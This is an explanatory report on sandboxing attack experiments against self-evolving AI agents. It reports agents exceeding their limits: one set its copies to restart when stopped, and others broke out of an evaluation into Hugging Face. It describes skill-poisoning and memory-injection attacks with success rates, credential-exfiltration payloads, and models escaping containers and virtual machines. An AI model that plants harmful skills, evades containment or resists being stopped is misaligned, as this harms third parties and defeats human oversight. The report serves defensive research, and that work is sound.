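# Sandboxing requirements for attack research on self-evolving AI agents

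## Self-evolving agents and what an attack experiment executes

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act. It reads a request, picks a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task or gives up. A self-evolving agent also changes its later behaviour by storing experience, rules or skills from earlier tasks. Security researchers attack such agents by feeding them poisoned records of past work, then running them again to see what they have learned. These experiments can execute code that a model wrote, send data to outside services and leave the agent behaving worse. They therefore need a sandbox, an environment that limits what executed code can read, change or contact. What the sandbox must enclose depends on where the agent stores its lessons and which of them run as code.

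### From task to skill and back

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent's state as the model's parameters, which training fixed, plus an external memory M. A session with a static agent changes neither, so the next session starts from an identical agent. The self-evolving agents in the study also keep their parameters fixed, but they rewrite the memory between sessions. The update is M′ = F(M, C), where C is the record of the session and M′ is the memory with which the next session begins. F is ordinary software, often a few extra calls to a language model with instructions to summarise. It turns the conversation into persistent memory, which is anything the agent stores in one session and can read in a later one.

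*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, divides self-evolution into steps that also fit other agents. The agent works on a task and produces a trajectory, which is the record of the interaction, including requests, replies, tool calls and their results. An update mechanism reads the trajectory and proposes something to keep, which may be a short lesson or a skill (a reusable procedure written as instructions, code or both). The system then accepts or discards the proposal, and discarding it leaves the agent unchanged. Accepted skills go into a skill bank, from which the agent can retrieve them. When a later task resembles an earlier one, the agent searches the bank, usually by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together), and loads the best matches. The new attempt produces another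 trajectory, and the process repeats.

Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent is self-evolving only if the material it stores shapes its later work. In attack research, likewise, a harmful record sitting in a log has not yet affected the agent's behavior, and researchers must run the agent again to learn whether it will.

The loop can also go wrong without an attacker. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes a memory framework of this type, warns that an agent may draw a flawed lesson from a task and that retrieval will then keep presenting the lesson as a trusted precedent. The paper still finds gains from stored experience with a model as capable as GPT-5.6, so developers have reason to keep building such memories.

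Agents differ in when they learn. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) separates offline agents, which gather experience first and apply it later, from online agents, which update their memory while in use. An experimenter can freeze an offline agent before testing it, whereas an online agent may learn from the test itself.

### Three designs, and what runs in each

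Voyager (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) is an agent that plays Minecraft and saves programs it has written for later use. GPT-4 writes code for a task, such as crafting a stone shovel. The system runs the code in the game and returns errors and observations to GPT-4 for another try. A separate GPT-4 instance judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, Voyager adds the program to its skill library, indexed by an embedding of the program's description. After four rounds without success, the agent moves to another task. For later tasks, Voyager retrieves the five most relevant programs and shows them to GPT-4, which can build new programs from them.

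Voyager runs code while the agent is writing a skill and again whenever it reuses one. The code is supposed to affect only the game, but the interpreter that executes it runs on a real computer, so the game world alone is not a sandbox.

ExpeL (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) keeps its past trajectories, and a model extracts "insights" from them, which are general advice in plain sentences. The model can add an insight, edit it, or vote it up or down. Each new insight starts with a score of two and is removed if its score falls to zero. At test time, the agent puts the whole list of insights into its prompt, together with the successful trajectories that most resemble the new task. Nothing in this memory runs as code, but the agent that reads it may still have tools, and bad advice can lead to a bad tool call.

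*AutoSkill* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sits between the two. It learns a user's standing preferences and working routines from dialogue. After a turn, an extraction model searches the user's recent messages for anything lasting and drafts a skill with a name, a description, instructions and a list of triggers. The system compares the draft with the most similar skill already in the bank, and a model then chooses whether to add, merge or discard it. Merging raises the version number; one skill for rewriting professional text had reached version 0.1.34. The paper calls a skill's instructions "executable", meaning that a language model follows them. The file that holds them, SKILL.md, is added to the prompt, and no interpreter runs it.

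An AutoSkill skill may have scripts stored beside its text file, SKILL.md, and other systems use the same format. *SkillMutator* (2026), a study of attacks on such skills, points out that the written instructions and the accompanying code together determine what a skill does. A reviewer who reads only SKILL.md can therefore miss some of the skill's behavior.

All three designs filter what they keep for usefulness. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists a unit test as Voyager's check and a language-model judge as AutoSkill's. ExpeL uses votes. Voyager's test checks whether the task succeeded, and AutoSkill's judge checks whether the draft is specific, reusable and new. A harmful procedure that works well can pass both checks.

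### An attack experiment, stage by stage

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked all three agents in *EvoSkill Injection*. They assembled 800 red-team trajectories, which researchers write to test whether an agent learns something harmful from them. In such an experiment, the harness is the software that calls the model, passes on its tool calls, manages its memory and records the results. A run is one execution of the experiment on one test case, from a stated starting state to shutdown.

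An attack experiment first gives the agent a poisoned record. Kim and colleagues presented each trajectory to the agent as ordinary history and never wrote to the skill bank themselves, so any harmful skill had to come from the agent's own pipeline. A skill that enters the bank through an attack is called an injected skill. No tool has to run at this stage because the researchers had already written the whole conversation.

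The opening stage of an attack experiment can be as low-risk as loading a text file or as risky as running an agent that has access to a command line. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) supplied only the requests, and the agent produced the trajectories by doing the work, which in one of the three test domains meant actually editing spreadsheets. The test agent in *Zombie Agents* takes in the poisoned content while browsing, and one of its tools executes shell commands.

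Next, the agent's pipeline processes the record. Models read it and draft a lesson or skill, the filter passes or rejects the draft, and the store changes. A Voyager-like agent also runs newly written code at this stage.

The harness then opens a new session, which clears the conversation but keeps the memory, so that a harmful reply cannot come from the earlier conversation still being in context. It asks a harmless-looking probe question related to the injected skill. If the agent retrieves the skill, the skill enters the prompt or runs, and the agent answers.

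The last step is to judge whether the attack succeeded. In Kim and colleagues' safety test, a language model decides whether each reply shows the harmful behaviour, and a search for refusal phrases sorts the remaining replies into explicit refusals and safe answers. Agents sometimes give harmful replies without any attack, so the team put the same questions to clean agents. With AutoSkill, 6.5 per cent of the clean agent's replies were harmful, compared with 19.2 per cent of the attacked agent's. Luo and colleagues score actions instead, and count a success only if the agent completes the original task correctly and also carries out the planted action exactly. For spreadsheets, this means inspecting the edited file. An experiment that scores changed files needs live tools, while one that scores replies can sometimes run without them.

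In the attack phase of *EvoSkill Injection*, an attacking model rewrites the record after a failed attempt and tries again, with up to four attempts per record. With 800 records, testing one type of attack on one agent can take as many as 3,200 attempts, too many for a person to watch individually.

The table shows what each stage can execute, store and send. The last column applies if the models run on a provider's servers, as in the study by Luo and colleagues, which used Amazon Bedrock for every model.

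| Stage | Executed | Stored | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned record goes in | Nothing, if researchers wrote the whole record; tool calls, if the agent produces it by working | The trajectory; any files the agent changed | Prompts to the agent's model; web requests, if it browses |
| Pipeline extracts a skill | Draft code, in designs that try a skill before keeping it | The skill, its index entry, perhaps a new version of an older skill | The trajectory, to the extracting model |
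| Fresh session probes the agent | Retrieved code and any tool calls | The new trajectory; in an online agent, perhaps another skill | The probe and the retrieved skill, to the agent's model |
| Judge scores the result | Nothing, or a program that inspects files | Replies, labels and logs | The reply, to the judging model |
| Failed attempt is rewritten | Nothing new | The judge's feedback and the revised record | Both, to the attacking model |

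Every row has an entry in the last column. Even if the agent never opens a web page, the experiment sends harmful material off the machine at every stage unless the researchers run the models themselves.

### The machines around the agent

The host is the machine that runs a sandbox. It may be a laptop or a rented server, and it often holds things unrelated to the experiment, such as colleagues' files, saved passwords or keys to paid services. A sandbox is defined by its purpose rather than its technology, so a laboratory may build one from a container or from a virtual machine with strict network rules.

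A container is an isolated group of processes, or running programs, that shares the host's kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Programs in a container have their own files and process list, but the host's kernel handles their requests to open files and connections.

A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and runs a separate kernel. Code inside it uses that kernel, and a layer of software called the hypervisor controls what reaches the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine that isolates a single workload.

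The harness can run separately from the code that the agent executes. Researchers often keep it outside the sandbox because it holds the access key for the model, and they let it pass only tool calls into the sandbox. If the harness also manages the agent's memory, the memory is outside the sandbox too.

Egress is any path by which data or requests leave the sandbox. Besides website visits, these paths include software package downloads, internet address lookups, calls to hosted models and writes to a folder that the sandbox shares with the host.

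A snapshot is a saved copy of the full state of an agent or a machine that researchers can restore later. A machine snapshot covers the machine's disks and sometimes its working memory, but not a database on another computer, even if the agent depends on it.

### Why resetting the machine may not reset the agent

Suppose a coding agent works inside a virtual machine and keeps its skill bank in a database on a separate server. The researchers take a snapshot of the virtual machine. A user then asks the agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent writes a short script that archives old files and deletes any that look temporary. The user is pleased, and the agent saves the procedure as a skill. However, the script mistakes some results files for temporary ones.

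The researchers restore the snapshot, which brings back the deleted files and removes the script, leaving no trace of the experiment on the machine. In the next session, someone asks the agent to tidy a folder. The agent queries the database, finds its skill, writes the script again and deletes the results a second time. The skill survives because the skill bank is not stored on the virtual machine's disk. If it were, restoring the snapshot would remove the skill too.

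To test learning, Voyager's developers deliberately kept the agent's skill library when they emptied its inventory and placed it in a new Minecraft world. The agent solved four unfamiliar tasks in all three attempts at each, averaging 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task. Without the library, it averaged 26 to 36 rounds and failed one attempt. The developers also gave the library to AutoGPT, a different agent that had solved none of the four tasks. AutoGPT then solved two of them in one of three attempts and a third in two of three. If the library contained an injected skill, the same transfer would carry the attack into a clean world or into an agent that nobody had attacked.

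Current systems make the separation easy to overlook. AutoSkill comes with a ready-made container setup in which a chat page and a programming interface share one skill bank, which is designed to survive container restarts. AutoSkill also extracts skills in the background while the user reads the reply, so researchers who copy the bank as soon as the reply appears may miss a skill added seconds later. Its search index is in a separate folder from the skills, so a reset has to clear both.

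An agent's memory can also spread beyond its own machine. *Evolver* (2026) describes an agent system that loads stored experience at the start of a session and can connect to EvoMap, a network where agents publish what they have learned and retrieve what others have contributed. If an agent publishes an injected skill there during a run, restoring its machine and local skill bank will not remove the published copy.

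## What spillover means and which experiments can cause it

Spillover is any effect of an experiment on people, systems, data or other experiments outside its stated scope, such as an agent publishing a skill to a shared network during a test. The definition only works if researchers write down before the run which machine, accounts and skill bank are in scope and which files the agent may change. An injected skill that deletes a colleague's results from a shared drive causes spillover, even if the same command would be within scope when run on a folder listed as disposable.

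Spillover includes effects that don't look like accidents. For example, a skill left over from one experiment can distort a later test of a supposedly clean agent, and this is harder to notice than a missing file.

### Five routes out of an experiment

**Executed code** can change whatever its process can reach, including files and programs on the host if nothing separates them. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) placed working malicious code in the skill libraries of coding agents. Across six models and 153 software tasks, the agents copied this code into new tools they wrote and stored on 20.3 to 41.8 per cent of tasks, and nearly every copy ran. When the team substituted five kinds of malware, including ransomware and a disk wiper, each model copied the code about as often as before. A laboratory therefore cannot rely on the model to reject a more dangerous payload (the part of an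 attack that does the harm).

**Network actions** affect systems that belong to someone else. A single tool call, such as sending a message, may be enough. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests whether a poisoned memory makes a simulated email assistant send a user's private information to an attacker. The same test on a researcher's own mailbox would send real private data to a real address.

**Stored state** causes spillover when a later run or another user retrieves it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked SkillClaw in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*. SkillClaw builds skills from many users' sessions and copies the accepted skills to every user, so poisoning a live installation for research would also poison other users' agents. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) uses a safer layout of 200 self-contained workspaces, each with its own memory file.

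**Exposed credentials** are passwords or access keys that the agent, or code it runs, can read. The main payload in *EVOMAL* collects environment variables, which are named settings that a program inherits when it starts, and sends them to a simulated attacker's server. Developers often keep keys in these variables. If the process had inherited a laboratory's real keys, the payload would send those. Deleting the sandbox afterwards would not help, because a copied key works until someone cancels it.

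**Harmful material** can leave the laboratory even when every program works as intended. Poisoned records, injected skills and harmful replies may go to a hosted model, into a carelessly shared folder, or into a public dataset.

### The same accident with four different causes

Suppose an experiment deletes a colleague's results from a shared drive. The researcher may have connected the wrong folder to the sandbox. A fault in the environment may have allowed writes to a folder marked read-only. The injected skill may have deleted the files, as it was built to do. Or the agent may have exceeded its scope to finish its task, for instance by clearing the drive because an ordinary job had run out of space.

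The colleague loses the same files in each case, but the precautions differ. A second person who reads the configuration can catch the wrong folder. A test write to the folder from inside the sandbox before the run reveals the faulty setting. A harmless payload reduces the damage a working skill can do. These precautions are weaker against an agent that exceeds its scope, because nobody planned the action and made it harmless beforehand. Limiting what the agent can reach is the dependable protection in that case.

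*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an agent that went beyond its instructions. The researchers tested whether an agent could break into machines on a contained network and copy itself between them. In two runs, the agent also set its copy to restart automatically if someone stopped it. Neither the harness's instructions nor the success criteria called for this. The researchers removed the restart mechanisms when they found them. The contained network kept this behaviour inside the experiment, but a plan that relied on stopping the process would have failed.

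Causes can also combine. An agent that exceeds its scope still needs a way out of the sandbox, which a configuration error or a sandbox fault may provide. If investigators listed only the agent's behavior as the cause in an incident report, they would leave that gap open for the next run.

Unplanned harmful actions are also harder to recognise in attack research because the harmful skill is supposed to work. An attempt to delete files is a warning sign in an ordinary evaluation, but here it may be the result that the researchers hoped to observe. They therefore need a record of the harmful actions they planned so that they can recognise any that they did not plan.

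### What the attack studies ran and what they left behind

Kim and colleagues built two benchmarks for *EvoSkill Injection*. The first, EvoSkillBench, contains the 800 red-team trajectories, 100 in each of eight categories such as physical harm, cybercrime and privacy violation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote them, guided by ten hand-written examples per category. Each trajectory includes a harmful request, an answer that fulfils it, and then a message encouraging the agent to keep the behaviour.

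The attack has three flows. The generation flow is meant to make the agent store a harmful skill, and the escalation flow is meant to replace that skill with a more harmful version. The reinforcement flow presents the skill's output as a success so that the agent will treat it as standard practice. The judge counts the attack as successful only if the agent retrieves a stored skill and its reply shows the harmful behaviour planted in that skill.

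The generation flow succeeded against AutoSkill running on GPT-4o-mini for 51.6 per cent of records within four attempts. The paper's introduction gives 43.5 per cent for generation, but according to the detailed results, that figure measures the generation objective within the reinforcement flow. The headline rates of 54.6 per cent for escalation and 49.9 per cent for reinforcement also come from that flow.

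The second benchmark, EvoSkillSafetyBench, has 800 harmless-looking questions. The team chose them because they overlap with skills the attacked agent had already stored, so the results apply to questions likely to activate an injected skill and give little evidence of how often one would activate in everyday use. The table compares clean agents with agents that had gone through the reinforcement flow, all on GPT-4o-mini.

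| Agent | Harmful replies, clean | Harmful replies, attacked | Explicit refusals, clean | Explicit refusals, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | 6.5% | 19.2% | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| Voyager | 5.5% | 32.5% | 19.2% | 33.1% |
| ExpeL | 8.8% | 15.2% | 16.2% | 51.0% |

Voyager's harmful replies rose almost sixfold. The larger change in ExpeL was in refusals, and after the attack it refused half the questions. If a poisoned ExpeL memory reached another research group, the group might notice only that the agent had become unhelpful and not suspect an attack.

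A skill bank can hold harmful skills even when the agent using it rarely gives harmful replies. Kim and colleagues added two warnings to the agents' instructions, telling them to distrust retrieved skills and to ignore any that conflicted with safety rules. Voyager's harmful replies fell to 5.2 per cent, slightly below the clean agent's rate. But the warnings acted only when the agent composed its reply and did not keep harmful skills out of the bank. Another agent that loaded the same bank without the warnings could still use the harmful skills.

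A model's resistance to injection does not justify lighter isolation. When GPT-4o-mini attacked an AutoSkill agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the attack achieved its generation objective for only 12.4 per cent of records. But 29.6 per cent of the agent's replies to the safety questions were harmful, the highest share of any model compared.

The paper's ethics statement refers to a "controlled research setting", but neither the main text nor the appendices name a sandbox or describe any limit on the network. Voyager normally executes the programs it drafts or retrieves, but Kim and colleagues do not state whether it did so in their experiment. Someone repeating the experiment therefore cannot tell from the paper whether the published result involved running code from poisoned skills.

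The agent in *Zombie Agents* had web tools and a command line, which gave it more obvious ways to cause damage. Yang and colleagues tested, with two kinds of memory, whether text planted on a web page would later make the agent leak data and run commands during unrelated tasks. In a rolling memory, which discards the oldest text as new text arrives, the planted instructions survived all 20 later rounds because they made the agent keep renewing them. In a searchable database of 3,000 entries, the attack left about 240 copies. Anyone cleaning that database would have to find them all, since one remaining copy could still turn up in a search.

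Some memory designs weakened the attack. It succeeded about 77 per cent of the time when the agent stored its raw history, and about 15 per cent or less when the agent condensed its history into lessons. That reduction is useful, but it hardly justifies giving the agent a real machine. The only detail the paper reports about isolation is that the commands ran in "a local environment", which could mean a disposable virtual machine or a researcher's laptop.

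Luo and colleagues chose much milder actions for their query-only attack. They planted a rule, meant to take effect only when a task contained a particular trigger, that required the agent to add an extra line to an answer or, in the spreadsheet tests, to write a code into one cell. Averaged over the three test domains, the attack succeeded on 45.6 per cent of triggered tasks with a skill-building system called SkillOpt and on 51.1 per cent with another called Trace2Skill, compared with zero for both without an attack.

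The planted rule also survived further learning. Luo and colleagues put the poisoned SkillOpt skills through up to five more updates using clean data, and the success rate stayed between 42.2 and 46.7 per cent. Researchers therefore can't rely on ordinary use after an experiment to remove the skill. The paper describes no isolation for the spreadsheet edits. The planted skill could do little harm because its chosen action was an unwanted cell entry, but that choice did not limit what the agent might do on its own initiative with the tools it had.

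Chen and colleagues went further and never executed the planted actions. Their poisoned records described harms such as sending out credentials and deleting source files, but the targets were dummy addresses, temporary paths and test settings. They then inspected the text of the resulting skill. With three poisoned records in a batch of 30, the planted behaviour appeared in 546 of 600 trials with SkillClaw and 369 of 600 with Trace2Skill. *SkillJack* (2026) likewise turned poisoned experience into persistent skills on two other systems.

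Researchers can therefore study how a harmful skill forms without letting an agent carry it out. They cannot tell from the skill's text alone whether an agent would follow it, and Chen and colleagues limit their claims accordingly.

### Can an experiment judged only on text do without a sandbox?

An experiment can do without a sandbox only if it executes nothing, shares nothing and releases nothing. In that case, the agent receives and returns text, a judge reads the result, and the worst outcome is a dangerous paragraph, which a container would not prevent.

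**Nothing is executed.** The scoring method does not show whether an experiment meets this condition. Voyager normally runs code while it learns, even if a judge reads only its final reply. ExpeL meets the condition when it has no tools. AutoSkill meets it in a plain chat if its skills have no scripts and the agent cannot run code.

Even a study designed around text can include a step in which an agent carries out tasks. To test whether a poisoned skill remained useful for ordinary work, Chen and colleagues had an agent attempt 100 normal spreadsheet tasks with the skill loaded. It fully solved 20 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent without a skill. The paper reports these scores but not whether the agent also tried to carry out the planted behaviour. The risk was low because the skill used dummy targets. If it had contained a real address or file path, this usefulness check could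 have become the most dangerous part of the project.

**Nothing is shared.** This condition fails when an attacked agent and a clean one use the same skill bank, or when researchers test a system such as SkillClaw that distributes skills to other users. Even an agent with no tools can break the condition through its memory alone.

Some experiments cannot wipe the memory after every step. In *EvoSkill Injection*, the escalation flow builds on what the generation flow stored, and the safety questions depend on the skills left in the bank. The memory must persist between phases, so the boundary must enclose the whole sequence and keep everything else out.

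Removing only what the researchers planted may not be enough either. In a five-round test, Wu and colleagues removed their malicious skills after the first round. One model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, still produced new malicious skills on 68 per cent of tasks at the end, because the copies it had made earlier were still in the library.

**Nothing is released.** A text-only experiment breaks this condition if it sends prompts to a hosted model. It also produces harmful text that someone must store. In the safety test by Kim and colleagues, the three attacked agents gave 536 replies that the judge labelled harmful, a label the paper reserves for actionable information or assistance. The 800 poisoned records also contain harmful answers. Kim and colleagues removed the dangerous details from the example in their paper, but they plan to release the code and both benchmarks and ask others to use them responsibly.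 Luo and colleagues have already made their attack code public.

An existing model wrote the 800 records from a modest set of examples, so a determined person could produce something similar. Publication also lets other researchers check the results and test defences. Both points weaken the case for keeping any single record secret, but they are less persuasive for a sorted, quality-checked collection that comes with the software to use it. A sandbox does not stop a researcher from uploading a file, so restricting access to the logs and reviewing material before publication address the risk more directly.

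The argument for doing without a sandbox therefore holds only if the agent has no tools or scripts, its memory is used for only one sequence of runs, the laboratory hosts the models itself, and the results stay in restricted storage. In such an experiment, a sandbox mainly protects against researcher error, such as forgetting to switch off a tool.

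## Isolating executed code from the host machine

A system call is a request that code makes to a kernel, such as to open a file or connect to a network. Methods of isolating code on one computer differ in which kernel handles these calls and how much of the host's kernel the code can still reach. In an attack experiment, the code may derive from a poisoned record, so a laboratory should expect some calls to be malicious.

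The table lists six arrangements from lightest to heaviest. gVisor, in the third row, is open-source software that acts as the kernel inside a container.

| Arrangement | Shared with the host | What one failure exposes | Speed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Kernel, and often the researcher's files and settings | Whatever the researcher's account can reach, or the whole host if the kernel fails | Almost no delay | The machine's real tools |
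| Container | Kernel | The host and every other container on it | Quick start, near-normal running speed | Most Linux software |
| Container with gVisor | Kernel, reached through gVisor | A restricted process on the host, with the host's kernel as the remaining barrier | Slower file and network access | Linux software, minus kernel features that gVisor lacks |
| MicroVM | Hardware and the host's virtualisation software | Only the microVM if its own kernel fails; possibly the host if the virtualisation software fails | Starts in a fraction of a second | A real Linux kernel with few devices |
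| Full virtual machine | The same, plus software that imitates many devices | As for a microVM, with more code that can fail | Starts in seconds, reserves more memory | Nearly everything, including Windows and a desktop |
| Separate physical machine | Network, and any connected storage or accounts | That machine, then whatever its network reaches | Slow to reinstall | Complete |

### One kernel for everything

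A restricted process is an ordinary program with extra limits enforced by the host's kernel. On Linux, coding agents often use Bubblewrap, which restricts the files and networks a process can see. On macOS, they use the built-in Seatbelt. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code's users have to switch this protection on. OpenCode has no sandbox, only rules about which commands need permission. A laboratory that attacks a ready-made coding agent should therefore check what the agent's default settings enforce.

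Restricted processes are attractive because they start quickly. *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes such a sandbox, aims for a start-up time below 10 milliseconds and argues that a container is excessive for a Python call that lasts 50 milliseconds. But a restricted process may still be able to read much of the host. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a Claude Code sandbox that allows reading, limits writing to the project folder and blocks the network by default. The payload in *EVOMAL* collects environment variables, which requires only read access. Gemini CLI, another of the eleven agents, removes variables that look like credentials before it runs each command, and a laboratory can also keep them from the process by starting it with no environment variables.

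Some tools rely on a list of forbidden commands instead. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A command list may catch accidents, but it is too weak to count as isolation.

The gVisor project states that "containers are not a sandbox." Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them (*Tracekit Box*, 2026).

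Blocking unneeded system calls reduces the kernel's exposure, but it can break software. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, needs 224. Choosing which calls to block is especially hard for self-evolving agents, because nobody knows in advance what code they will write. A strict filter may stop a skill from working, but loosening it to avoid this leaves most of the kernel exposed.

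### Putting a second kernel in between

gVisor answers the code's system calls itself. Its main component, the Sentry, is a fresh implementation of Linux's interface that runs as an ordinary program on the host. When the code asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and the host's kernel never sees the request. For some other requests the Sentry does call the host, from a tightly restricted process. The gVisor project's *Introduction to gVisor security* argues that an attacker would have to defeat both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. That is an argument from design by the software's developers, though a plausible one.

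*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare system built on gVisor, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40 per cent to the time taken to read files sequentially. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so the delay hardly mattered. Fidelity is the greater concern, because a program will fail if it needs a kernel feature that gVisor has not reproduced.

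A microVM avoids that problem by running a real Linux kernel of its own. Firecracker, which Amazon built to run customers' code in microVMs, has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a widely used general-purpose alternative. Agache and colleagues report that a Firecracker microVM has less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead and starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds.

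At that speed, a laboratory can use a new machine for every attempt. One type of attack in *EvoSkill Injection* can take 3,200 attempts, and starting a new machine for each would add less than seven minutes in total. Loading the agent's software takes longer, but a prepared disk image avoids most of the installation work. Start-up time is therefore a poor reason to settle for a plain container.

To keep its codebase small, Firecracker omits support for graphics processors and USB devices, and it can't start Windows without major changes. Products built on microVMs also vary in the capabilities they support. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of everyday capabilities on five sandboxes for coding agents, including its own. Two passed 19 tests and the other three passed 12. In attack research, an injected skill that fails because the sandbox lacks a tool can look like a failed attack. Researchers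 can check for this by first running harmless skills that use the same tools.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran the same Python workload in five sandbox products and counted the distinct system calls that reached the host, as a measure of how much of the host's kernel each product uses. Three microVM products made between 8 and 25, gVisor 41, and a container product 62. Fewer kinds of call generally give an attacker fewer options, but the count doesn't measure whether a particular call is safe, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall.

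They also found that a strong design can run on old software. The self-hosted version of E2B, a Firecracker product, used by default a Firecracker release that its developers had selected 399 days earlier. Daytona, the container product, included the recent fixes to its container software by default. Reviewers of an experiment should ask for software version numbers as well as the type of sandbox. The evidence for choosing one type over another is also weaker than product pages suggest. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

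### When a virtual machine is not enough

An experiment needs a full virtual machine if the agent works with Windows, a graphical desktop or unusual devices. However, each device the machine emulates adds software that can fail. According to Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an off-the-shelf full virtual machine more than once when a tester told it to, but against Firecracker it only crashed the host. The test involved one tester on one computer, and the article acknowledges that more time might have changed the Firecracker result. Still, the escapes show that an ordinary virtual machine is not a sufficient barrier for every model. The article recommends using minimal virtual machines, installing updates promptly, setting time limits and creating a new environment for each use.

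If colleagues run experiments on the same host, a host crash ends their runs and may corrupt their results. This is spillover even if no code leaves the sandbox. Using a separate physical machine prevents it, and also removes the shared kernel, memory and virtualisation software as possible points of failure.

The risks that remain with a separate machine are less obvious. A spare laptop on the office network, signed in to a researcher's account, may expose more than a microVM with no network. Reinstalling the machine between runs takes time, and malicious code with full control might alter firmware that a disk reinstall does not replace. A separate machine is most justified when an experiment uses a highly capable model and needs the devices of a full virtual machine.

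### A sandbox inside a sandbox

Testing whether a sandbox holds requires letting a model try to escape it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark built for this purpose at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The benchmark's layout suits any experiment whose inner barrier might fail.

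The harness, an open-source program called Inspect, runs on the host. It starts a virtual machine, places a text file called the "flag" in that machine's file system, and then starts a container inside the machine. The researchers deliberately put a known weakness in the container, but the virtual machine has no known weakness. Inspect calls the model, receives its commands and passes them through the virtual machine into the container. The model has one tool for running commands and another for submitting an answer, and it succeeds only if it submits the exact text of the flag.

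A model that escapes the container reaches the flag but is still inside the virtual machine, which separates it from the host, the harness and the access keys for the model. The researchers can therefore observe a real container escape without risking their own computers.

Leading models of late 2025 reliably escaped containers with common configuration mistakes but failed on the hardest of the 18 public tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, later succeeded at least once on every task. The comparison is not quite equal because the newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the older ones 2.5 million. All the tasks contained planted weaknesses, so the results do not show how often a model would escape a well-configured, up-to-date container.

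During development, models also found four unintended routes to the flag, some through default settings in the virtual machine, the outer layer of the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues found these routes by reading the records of successful attempts, then closed them. In the longer runs, models sometimes crashed the container or the whole virtual machine, and all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts ended with an unresponsive sandbox. If the harness had been inside the virtual machine, it could have crashed too, and the record of the run could have been lost.

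The benchmark did not test escapes from the virtual machine, and its containers could contact the internet. Attack researchers who copy its layout therefore have to add network controls. The basic layout still matches advice that Marchand and colleagues cite from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is to use a virtual machine at minimum, with a container inside it to remove further privileges.

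Before July 2026, OpenAI's research platform gave each training or evaluation run its own container environment. After its agents left an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, OpenAI began requiring a microVM for every workload on that platform on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. Its longer-term plan requires virtual-machine-based sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code from models, a description that fits code from a poisoned skill.

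OpenAI's microVM rule is good evidence of what the company now considers a minimum, but weaker evidence that microVMs would have prevented the incident. The sandbox was already inside a virtual machine, and on 9 July two agents separately gained administrator rights in that machine. They then reached the internet through a shared software service. OpenAI also cut network access on the day it introduced the microVM rule, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

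### Where each part of a self-evolving agent runs

Placement is simple in SandboxEscapeBench, where the model's commands run in the container and everything else runs outside. A self-evolving agent also has a skill extractor, a loader that brings stored skills into a new session, and often a database for its memory. *EvoSkill Injection* and the related attack studies do not compare placements for these parts, so the following argument is inferred from how such systems work.

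Suppose the harness is a Python program on a researcher's workstation, and it sends every tool call to a well-configured microVM. The agent's skills are Python files in a folder beside the harness. When a session starts, the loader imports each file to read the skill's name and description. Importing a Python file also runs its top-level statements. Code in an injected skill could therefore run on the workstation, within reach of the model's access key, before the agent made any tool calls. The log of sandboxed commands would not record this code because it ran outside the microVM.

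Developers have made a similar mistake in a released product. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code from a project folder run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, the program read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could name a command to run. Anthropic fixed the flaws by postponing that step until the user had agreed. Researchers should likewise distrust a skill folder in an attack experiment, but they should never start trusting it. The loader can read names and descriptions from a plain text file and leave the code for the sandbox to run.

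The extractor can also run code outside the sandbox. In a design like AutoSkill, it sends text to a model and saves the text that comes back, which is fairly safe on the host if the program treats the result purely as data. In a design like Voyager, learning includes running the draft code to test it. If the learning software runs that test directly instead of through a tool call, a sandbox that covers only tool calls won't contain it.

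Anthropic moved the agent loop of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, out of the virtual machine because the whole product became unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. The agent loop is the program that calls the model and passes on its commands. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal because code still ran inside the virtual machine. That judgement holds if the loop only passes messages, but it would not hold if the loop loaded learned skills as code.

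The nested layout can avoid this problem if the laboratory splits the harness in two. The part that handles learning and memory goes into the outer virtual machine, while the part that starts runs, holds the keys and keeps the records stays outside it.

| Component | Suggested place | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and skill code | Inner sandbox | No exceptions for "trusted" skills |
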